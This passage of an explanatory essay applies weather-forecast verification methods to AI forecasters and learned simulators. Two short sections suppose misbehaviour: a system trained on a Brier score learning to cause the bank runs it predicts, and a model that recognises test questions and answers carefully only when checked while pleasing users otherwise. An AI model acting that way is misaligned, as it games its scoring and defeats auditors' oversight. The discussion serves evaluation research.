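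Testing on a single date causes a further problem even without leakage. Suppose many questions about 2025 depend on who wins the US election in 2024, and each candidate has an even chance. An honest forecaster averages over both possibilities. If several others each assume a winner, one that guesses correctly will probably top the ranking. Paleka and colleagues recommend tests with several separate start dates, for much the same reason that weather centres prefer extra dates to extra ensemble members in reforecasts. All 287 questions in FABench's first release have the same start date, but its question generator can produce sets for other dates.

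### Models that stop at a date

A cleaner solution is to train a model only on text written before a certain date. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes 12 such models, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts in training. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes models with up to 4 billion parameters and reports language skills approaching those of two ordinary models of similar size, Gemma-3-4B and LLaMA-7B.

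These models come closest to weather reforecasts because auditors can test them on many years of events whose outcomes are not in the training data. But auditors want to know about today's leading systems, which are far more capable, and they can learn little about those systems from a small model's record. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the accuracy of its dated models as a conservative lower bound.

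Parallel runs are easier to adopt. An auditor can give the old and new versions of a model the same live questions and compare their scores question by question. Li and colleagues made a similar paired comparison on settled questions. Claude Opus 4.6's Brier score was 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1's, a statistically significant difference, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not differ significantly from Sonnet 4.5. The models could not search, so the result might not hold for complete forecasting systems, but it shows that an upgrade can fail to improve forecasts.

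The auditor also needs to know that the version being scored stays fixed. Metaculus kept its own bots unchanged throughout the spring tournament but allowed other developers to update theirs. An entrant's score in such a tournament measures how well the developer's service performed over the season, and may not describe any single version of the bot.

### Ensembles of answers

Developers often ask a model the same question several times and combine the answers, as Metaculus does with five forecasts from each of its own bots. This reduces random variation but not mistakes the model makes every time. If each answer has an error variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging ten answers lowers the variance to 0.91, and averaging a thousand lowers it only to about 0.90.

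Using different models has limited benefit because their errors are correlated. Li and colleagues found that the squared errors of two models on the same question had an average correlation of 0.42 for events up to the end of 2024, and 0.62 for events after June 2025. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome gives every sensible forecaster a large error. But the increase was concentrated among the four Claude models, whose answers became more alike.

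The quality of the bots in a team matters as well as their variety. The team of the ten top bots scored −0.26 against the professionals in summer 2026, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

An auditor can run the spread-error test on numerical questions as follows:

1. Ask the model for a possible outcome n times, starting afresh each time. If it gives its best estimate instead, the answers may agree closely even when the model is very uncertain.
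2. Divide the answers and the outcome by the quantity's usual variation before the forecast date, so that car deliveries and petrol prices are on the same scale.
3. Average the variance of the answers over all questions and multiply by (n + 1)/n. A reliable ensemble's mean should have about this squared error.
4. Sort the questions by spread and check that the errors are larger where the spread is wider.

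Suppose ten answers per question have an average variance of 0.05, and their mean has an average squared error of 0.60. A reliable ensemble with that spread would have an average squared error of 0.055, so the typical error is more than three times what it should be for that spread. With 100 independent questions and normally distributed errors, the measured squared error has a standard error of about 14%, so the difference is too large to be due to chance.

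Models can also rank differently on numerical questions. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests forecasts of events in a simulated world, found that some models ranked well on the Brier score but lower on a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). ForecastBench planned to add questions about quantiles in autumn 2026.

### Events that happen at the wrong time

One FABench question asks whether OpenAI will release GPT-6 by 30 September 2026. Scoring forecasts against a single deadline creates the same difficulty as scoring rain forecasts in a single grid cell. Suppose one forecaster gives an event an 80% chance of happening in June, 10% in July and 10% in August, while another is certain it will happen in December. The event happens in July. On the question "Will it happen by the end of June?", the first forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.64 and the second gets a perfect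 0.

The auditor can fix this by asking for the probability at several deadlines and adding up the Brier scores. With deadlines at the end of each month from June to December, the first forecaster gets 0.64 + 0.01 = 0.65. The second is wrong at all five deadlines from July to November and gets 5. This total is the ranked probability score used in the AI Weather Quest, applied to time, and it remains proper. All seven deadlines concern one event, so the auditor counts them as one case when calculating uncertainty.

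An auditor could instead accept any date within a month of the forecast date. For a June forecast, forecasters who know this should state the probability that the event will happen between May and July, since that is what the auditor will score. The auditor therefore has to fix the window in advance and not widen it afterwards, which would turn misses into hits.

### Recalibration

The standard correction for language models, called Platt scaling, fits two numbers, a and b, to past forecasts:

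ln[p′ / (1 − p′)] = a + b × ln[p / (1 − p)]

Here p is the stated probability and p′ the corrected one. If the model is overconfident, b is below 1. With a = 0 and b = 0.7, a 90% forecast becomes 82% and a 10% forecast becomes 18%. Like the relabelling of rain forecasts, this correction can improve reliability but not discrimination.

When Metaculus applied such a correction to bot forecasts from the first half of 2025, the Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. This is a useful gain for a correction with two fitted parameters, and it is about half as large as the best Claude model's advantage over the baseline in Li's test.

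Recalibration can also change which of two closely matched forecasters scores better. In 2024 Long Phan and colleagues reported that their system beat a crowd of human forecasters on 177 past questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952. Before the team recalibrated it with Platt scaling, the system had scored 0.0999, which was worse than the crowd. They did not apply Platt scaling to the crowd's forecasts. Danny Halawi, who had built an earlier forecasting system, could not reproduce the lead on other questions.

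FABench included two models, JEV 1.13.0 and StartLux 27B, whose developers had trained them to give calibrated probabilities. They answered without searching, and their Brier scores were close to that of a constant 50% forecast. Models trained for calibration still need information about an event to forecast it well.

Developers replace language models every few months, and a correction fitted to one version may not suit the next. The auditor therefore has to collect enough forecasts with known outcomes before the next upgrade, or refit the correction on a backtest, which risks leakage.

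### Failure reviews

Wang and colleagues recorded every search and page that their models used, so they could investigate individual failures. Search lowered the models' average Brier score from above 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%, to below it on 41 of the 287 questions. It raised the score from below 0.25 to above it on 11 questions, and on another 76 the score was above 0.25 with or without search.

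Tracing representative cases revealed several recurring mistakes. Some models gave more weight to a specific rumour about a launch date than to a newer official statement. Others followed box-office forecasts that all overestimated a film's opening, or applied one coin's production schedule to a different coin.

Calling all 76 questions failures would be wrong. Unlikely things sometimes happen, so even a perfectly reliable forecaster whose probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100% would have a Brier score above 0.25 on a quarter of questions, close to the 26% that Wang and colleagues found. To show that a mistake causes bad forecasts, an auditor would also have to check how often it appears in good ones, as meteorologists did when they compared forecast busts with unusually good forecasts.

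Some failures have simpler causes. The developer of one Metaculus bot found that it had lost 80 points on a single question because of a mix-up over units.

### Differences in reporting

Language-model benchmarks use different scores. FABench reports a Brier Index, defined as

100 × (1 − √Brier score)

so that always saying 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. ForecastBench uses the same index after its difficulty adjustment, and Metaculus uses logarithmic scores. GPT-6 Astra's 58.4 on FABench therefore cannot be compared with the 67.9 that the best models had on ForecastBench in spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. The questions and the adjustment both differ.

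The square root also makes the index for a single question depend on the absolute error, which rewards rounding forecasts to 0% or 100%. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged this after a reader pointed it out, but said it does not affect the ForecastBench ranking. An index calculated from the average over many questions ranks systems in the same order as the average itself.

Paleka and colleagues recommend that developers publish at least a Brier score, a measure of reliability and a logarithmic score. This would be a modest version of the fixed set of measures that the WMO requires. Testing AI forecasters on the same questions and dates would help even more, because no formula can make scores on different questions fully comparable.

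### Learned simulators

Other AI systems predict what a camera or sensor will record next, sometimes after an action such as turning a steering wheel. Developers use these learned simulators to generate video and to train robots and self-driving cars. They can check the predictions almost immediately. A camera that takes 30 images a second provides 108,000 outcomes an hour, but the errors from one image to the next are closely correlated. If that correlation is 0.99, the hour of images is equivalent to only about 540 independent cases.

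An auditor can compare a predicted image directly with the camera image, without interpreting what happened. Positions of cars and pedestrians are more useful for safety, but another AI system usually extracts them from the images. Like a weather analysis, these positions may then share errors with the predictions they are used to check. A laser scanner would provide a more independent check.

Comparing images pixel by pixel brings back the double penalty, so a simulator that shows a cyclist half a metre too far left can score worse than one that leaves the cyclist out. Object-based methods work better here because they can distinguish a missing cyclist from a misplaced one.

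The spread-error test needs little change to work on a learned driving simulator. Suppose an auditor uses the simulator to generate 20 continuations from the same moment in each of many recorded drives, and measures how far along the road a pedestrian is two seconds later. If the average variance across continuations is 0.25 m², the average squared error of their mean position should be about 0.26 m². An error of 1 m² would mean that pedestrians are much less predictable in reality than in the simulator, and a car trained in it might leave them too little room.

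AI weather models are also learned simulators, and the raw ranges from the three AI and hybrid ensembles that Asch and colleagues tested were mostly too narrow. Driving and robotics simulators may have the same fault, which is a reason to run the test on them.

Predictions about the effects of actions are harder to audit than weather forecasts. If a driver braked, the recording shows what happened after braking, so an auditor cannot use it to check a driving simulator's prediction for swerving. The auditor has to try swerving in a safe setting or find similar moments when another driver swerved.

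### Which practices transfer

| Practice | Does it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proper scores, baselines and reliability diagrams | As it is | The formulas need only probabilities and outcomes |
| Live scoring | As it is | Metaculus and ForecastBench already do it, and simulators can use each new recording |
| Parallel runs of old and new versions | As it is | Both versions can answer the same questions, provided the developer keeps them fixed |
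| Independent truth | With changes | World events need written rules and a grader unrelated to the forecaster; simulators need a separate sensor |
| Spread-error tests | With changes | Numerical answers need a common scale, and repeated answers must represent possible outcomes |
| Tolerance for near misses | With changes | Several deadlines replace neighbouring grid cells; simulators can use object-based methods |
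| Statistical correction | With changes | It works on language models, but each upgrade may require a new fit |
| Failure reviews | With changes | Search records help, but auditors need successful forecasts for comparison |
| Reforecasts over many years | Not yet for leading language models | Models with strict date limits are much smaller; simulators can use recordings kept out of training |
| Common rules for exchanging scores | Not yet | FutureEval, ForecastBench and FABench differ in their questions, dates and scores |

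## Why frequent outcomes make weather an easy case

AI auditors can borrow most of meteorology's methods, but meteorologists developed those methods under unusually good conditions. AI world models meet these conditions only in part:

| Condition | Weather forecasts up to two weeks ahead | Learned simulators | AI forecasts of world events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many outcomes arrive soon | Yes | Yes, within seconds | For some questions, but others take decades |
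| Independent instruments measure them | Mostly | If there is a separate sensor | Rarely, since people or AI systems judge them |
| The forecast does not change the outcome | Yes | Yes for past recordings, no once a car acts on the prediction | Not always |
| Similar situations recur | Yes, except for record extremes | In ordinary traffic, but rarely in accidents | For elections more than for new technologies |
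| The system behaves the same when tested | Yes | Probably | Uncertain if it can recognise a test |

### Waiting for 320 cases

It takes about 320 independent cases to check a 30% forecast to within 5 percentage points. The time needed to collect them varies enormously:

| Forecast | Time to collect 320 independent cases |
|---|---|
| Rain at one site, with a 30% forecast every day | About 11 months |
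| The same, if successive days have a correlation of 0.3 | About 20 months |
| An AI tournament with 30 such forecasts every four months | About 3½ years |
| One seasonal forecast a year | 320 years |
| A single question about 2040 | Never |

If forecasters say 30% on one day in ten, a single site needs almost nine years to collect enough of those forecasts to check, so weather services combine many sites. The forecasting company meteoblue checked its July 2026 temperature forecasts at 78,561 stations, according to its *Forecast Transparency*. Neighbouring stations add little information because their weather is similar, but stations on different continents have nearly independent weather.

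The 3½ years for an AI tournament is longer than most language models stay in use. Auditors can measure overall skill sooner, because every question counts towards a Brier score, whatever the stated probability. But asking more questions would help little with forecasts about 2040, because all the answers would arrive together and many would depend on the same developments. If the errors on any two questions had a correlation of 0.1, 300 questions would provide about as much information as ten independent ones.

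### Measurement and recurrence

A thermometer gives the same reading whatever the forecast was, but many tests of AI weather models use analyses from physics-based models. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) points out that if weather centres let those models deteriorate, the data for judging AI models would get worse too. Forecasts of world events are harder to check independently than weather forecasts, because someone has to interpret what happened.

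Verifiers also need similar situations to recur. A reliability diagram groups all 30% forecasts together, which is reasonable for rain because next month's showers will resemble last month's. With world events, a good average can hide failures on unfamiliar questions. Suppose an AI system gives a 30% chance on 300 questions. The event happens 30% of the time on the 270 routine questions but 60% of the time on the 30 unprecedented ones. The overall frequency is 33%, well within the margin of error. The auditor would conclude that the system is reliable, although it is badly wrong on the questions where people have the least experience to rely on.

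### When a forecast changes its outcome

A weather forecast changes what people do, but not the weather itself. Forecasts of storm damage are different, because a good warning reduces the damage. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which infected them, so his predictions would have received excellent verification scores.

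Proper scores stop being proper when the forecast affects the outcome. Suppose an AI system publishes a probability p of a bank run, and the forecast frightens depositors, so the actual chance becomes 10% + 0.8p. The only forecast that matches the resulting chance is 50%, and its expected Brier score is 0.25. Forecasting 0% leaves a 10% chance of a run, and forecasting 100% raises the chance to 90%, but both have a better expected score of 0.10. A system trained on this score could therefore learn to cause bank runs.

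A guardrail that blocks every action with more than a 1% predicted chance of harm creates a different problem, because nobody finds out what the blocked actions would have done. The reliability diagram has no points above 1%, so the auditor can't tell whether a 50% warning is accurate or far too cautious. To find out, the auditor would have to run a random sample of the blocked actions in an isolated copy of the environment, and the results would be useful only if the copy were realistic enough.

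### Systems that can recognise a test

ECMWF's physics-based model solves the same equations whether or not anyone verifies the result. Its developers may tune it to popular scores, but the tuning applies to every forecast, scored or not.

The question given to a language model may contain signs of a test, such as a standard format or precise rules for settling the answer, and it usually includes the date when people will know the answer. A system could therefore learn to give careful probabilities on questions that people will soon check, and answers that please its users on the rest. Collecting more outcomes would not reveal this, because they would all come from the first kind of question.

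### Feedback and human forecasters

In the 1970s Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler examined rain probabilities from US National Weather Service forecasters and found them very reliable. The forecasters made the same kind of forecast every day and soon learned whether it had rained.

Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement, and Klein had studied the successes of firefighters and nurses. They agreed that people can trust an expert's intuition only if the environment is regular enough to contain useful clues and the expert has had a chance to learn them through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise depends on such conditions.

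In a 1992 review, James Shanteau found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and accountants, but poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. The same person can also be good at one task and bad at another. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature and rain better than hail. Intelligence analysts may get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements, but Kahneman and Klein call the feedback on long-term ones "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Analysts may then carry confidence from their short-term judgements over to their long-term ones.

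These comparisons don't isolate the effect of feedback. Rain is also easier to predict than political crises, and from 1972 the rain forecasters had statistical guidance from MOS. Feedback doesn't always correct overconfidence. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. The training school's results showed that his unit's assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt sure about each new candidate.

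Kahneman and Klein also conclude that long-term political forecasting is impossible. They rely on Philip Tetlock's study, in which experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. The study is good evidence that the experts lacked skill at such forecasting, but weaker evidence that it is impossible, since Kahneman and Klein accept that algorithms can find regularities too faint for people to notice. An AI system might do better, but its developers would have the same shortage of feedback. They can train it only on questions with known answers, and the recent questions that already have answers mostly had short deadlines.

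### Why frequent scoring is not enough

ECMWF has had decades of daily outcomes against which to check its physics-based ensemble, yet in 2022 the ensemble's spread was still too narrow for temperatures near the ground. The ensemble can also become unreliable at longer lead times. Palmer and Weisheimer (2018), in *A Simple Pedagogical Model Linking Initial-Value Reliability with Trustworthiness*, tested ECMWF's forecasts of unusually dry weeks in Europe from 80 start dates between 1989 and 2008. The probabilities were reliable for days 4–11. From days 12–18 onwards the reliability curve was flat, meaning that dry weeks were no more common after high probabilities than after low ones.

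Palmer and Weisheimer attribute the flatness to model errors that grow slowly. A simpler explanation may account for part of it: a small ensemble's probabilities vary by chance even when nothing is predictable. Rupp, Spaeth and Birner (2026) report in *A spread-versus-error framework to reliably quantify the potential for subseasonal windows* that the reliability of forecast uncertainty several weeks ahead varies strongly by region.

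Developers can learn from frequent scoring that an ensemble is too narrow, but not why, and fixing it may take more computing power than they have. *A Vision for Numerical Weather Prediction in 2030* (2020) says it is unrealistic to expect raw ensembles to be fully reliable and recommends statistical correction. Frequent outcomes make that correction possible. An AI system that is overconfident about 2040 may be no worse than an uncorrected weather ensemble, but nobody has the outcomes needed to correct it.

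### Using seasonal forecasts to judge climate projections

Climate scientists have long had to judge forecasts they can't check. If a model projects more dry winters in the 2080s, nobody can score that projection for decades. Comparing several models helps only partly, because they may all have the same fault. For example, most simulate too few of the long-lasting areas of high pressure that bring drought to Europe.

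Palmer, Doblas-Reyes and colleagues (2008), in *Toward seamless prediction*, proposed using seasonal forecasts as a substitute test. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model's response to greenhouse gases depends partly on fast processes such as cloud formation.
2. The same processes affect the model's seasonal forecasts.
3. If the model gets them wrong, its seasonal forecasts will probably be unreliable.
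4. Unreliable seasonal forecasts are therefore a reason to discount the model's climate projections for the same region and kind of weather.

The slope of the seasonal reliability diagram can determine the size of the discount. Suppose a third of winters used to be dry and a model projects 60% for the 2080s. If the slope is 0.25, the corrected probability is 33% + 0.25 × (60% − 33%), or about 40%. In his 2008 talk *Towards the Seamless Prediction of Weather and Climate*, Palmer gave dry winters in northern Europe as a case for such a discount. Climate models projected a strong change in them, but seasonal forecasts of them were unreliable.

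Adam Scaife and colleagues objected in 2009 that seasonal forecasts predict the climate's natural ups and downs, which have little to do with its long-term response to greenhouse gases. Peter Stott and colleagues added in 2016 that a model could correctly estimate how climate change affects an event even if nobody could have predicted the event.

Palmer and Weisheimer replied with a thought experiment. A ball drops onto a ridge and rolls down one of two channels into a left or right cup. The channels have a twist in the version that represents reality, but not in the model. The ball lands in each cup half the time in both versions, so the model's climatology is perfect. A fan representing greenhouse gases then blows on the ball, which makes the left cup more likely in the model but less likely in reality.

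Short forecasts can reveal the fault before anyone turns on the fan. From some starting points, the model gives a 100% chance that the ball will land in the left cup, but it always lands in the right one. If all the starting points are equally common, the ball lands in the left cup half the time whether the forecast chance of that is 0%, 50% or 100%, so the reliability curve is flat. This answers Scaife's claim that short forecasts are largely irrelevant, but it doesn't show how often real climate models have such faults.

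### Two tests of the proposal

Matsueda, Weisheimer and Palmer (2016), in *Calibrating Climate Change Time-Slice Projections with Estimates of Seasonal Forecast Reliability*, tested a way to correct climate projections without waiting for the real outcomes. They treated a Japanese climate model with a 20 km grid as the truth and compared a version with a 180 km grid against it. They measured the coarse version's seasonal reliability for 1979–2003, then used the result to correct its projections for 2075–2099 in 21 land regions. The correction reduced the error most for dry Mediterranean summers, by 34%.

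The test favored the proposal because Matsueda and colleagues chose the correction strength for each region by finding which one brought the projections closest to the stand-in truth. Applying no correction was one of the options, so the method could not make the results worse. The Mediterranean result is more convincing because the best choice there was the full correction, which the proposal prescribes anyway. But regions with poorer seasonal reliability did not seem to improve more, although the argument implies that they should. The experiment also used the same sea temperatures in both versions, so it did not test errors in the ocean.

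Christensen and Berner (2019), in *From reliable weather forecasts to skilful climate response*, examined the assumption that the same errors matter at both time scales. For a small, constant push f, such as extra greenhouse gas, the average response of a system is

response = ∫₀^∞ M(τ) f dτ

where M(τ) describes how a push affects the system a time τ later. Suppose one process fades exponentially over 10 days and another over 10 years. The integral for each equals its fading time, so the slow process contributes 365 times as much to the response. A 30-day forecast covers 95% of the fast process's contribution but less than 1% of the slow one's. Reliable weather forecasts are therefore weak evidence about climate, while seasonal and longer forecasts are more informative.

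Christensen and Berner then tried three forecast models on a small set of equations that behaves somewhat like the atmosphere:

| Forecast model | Short forecasts | Response to a constant push |
|---|---|---|
| Main equations plus persistent random noise | Reliable | Good |
| Main equations plus noise with no memory | Unreliable | Right for one of two kinds of push |
| Linear statistical model | Reliable | Poor |

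The linear model had large errors, but its ensemble spread out fast enough to cover them, so it was reliable without representing the system well. Its forecasts also lost skill much sooner than the others', which would have warned a verifier who looked beyond reliability. The second model was unreliable but still got a response right, because its errors were in the fast processes. That is a problem for the claim by Palmer's group that reliability is necessary, though not sufficient, for trusting a projection. Poor seasonal reliability is therefore a reason to doubt a projection, but not proof that it is wrong.

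Bröcker and colleagues note that the training data for AI weather models don't usually include carbon dioxide levels, so daily scores can't show how a model would respond to a change in them. Beucler and colleagues therefore set two minimum requirements for AI climate models: developers must be able to vary influences such as greenhouse gases separately, and they must test the model in conditions outside its training data.

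### AI systems that answer both kinds of question

The seamless argument could also apply to an AI system that forecasts both next year's events and those of 2040. Suppose it gives a 50% chance of some kind of disaster by 2040, when an estimate based on the historical rate would be 10%. If its reliability diagram for one-year questions has a slope of 0.5, the correction used for dry winters lowers the forecast to 30%, though that figure depends on several assumptions.

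The system would have to produce its answers about next year and about 2040 in the same way. If it looks up recent news for next year's events but relies on general arguments for 2040, its record on next year's events is weak evidence of how accurate it will be about 2040. It would also have to take the same care when it can tell that nobody will check the answer soon. An auditor could partly test this by asking questions that look impossible to check but whose answers the auditor already knows, such as questions about unpublished results.

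The errors that matter for 2040 would also have to show up within a year, and some won't. Suppose the system assumes that use of a technology grows by 30% a year when the true rate is 20%. Its estimate will be 0.7% too high after a month and 8% too high after a year, but after 14 years it will be about three times the true value. Short-term questions would hardly reveal the mistake, just as a 30-day weather forecast hardly tests a process that takes ten years.

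Auditors can compare the system's reliability over a week, a month and a year to see whether it declines, but they can't assume that the trend will continue. ECMWF's forecasts of dry weeks were reliable for days 4–11, but the reliability curve was flat a week later, and a verifier couldn't have predicted that from the days 4–11 results alone.
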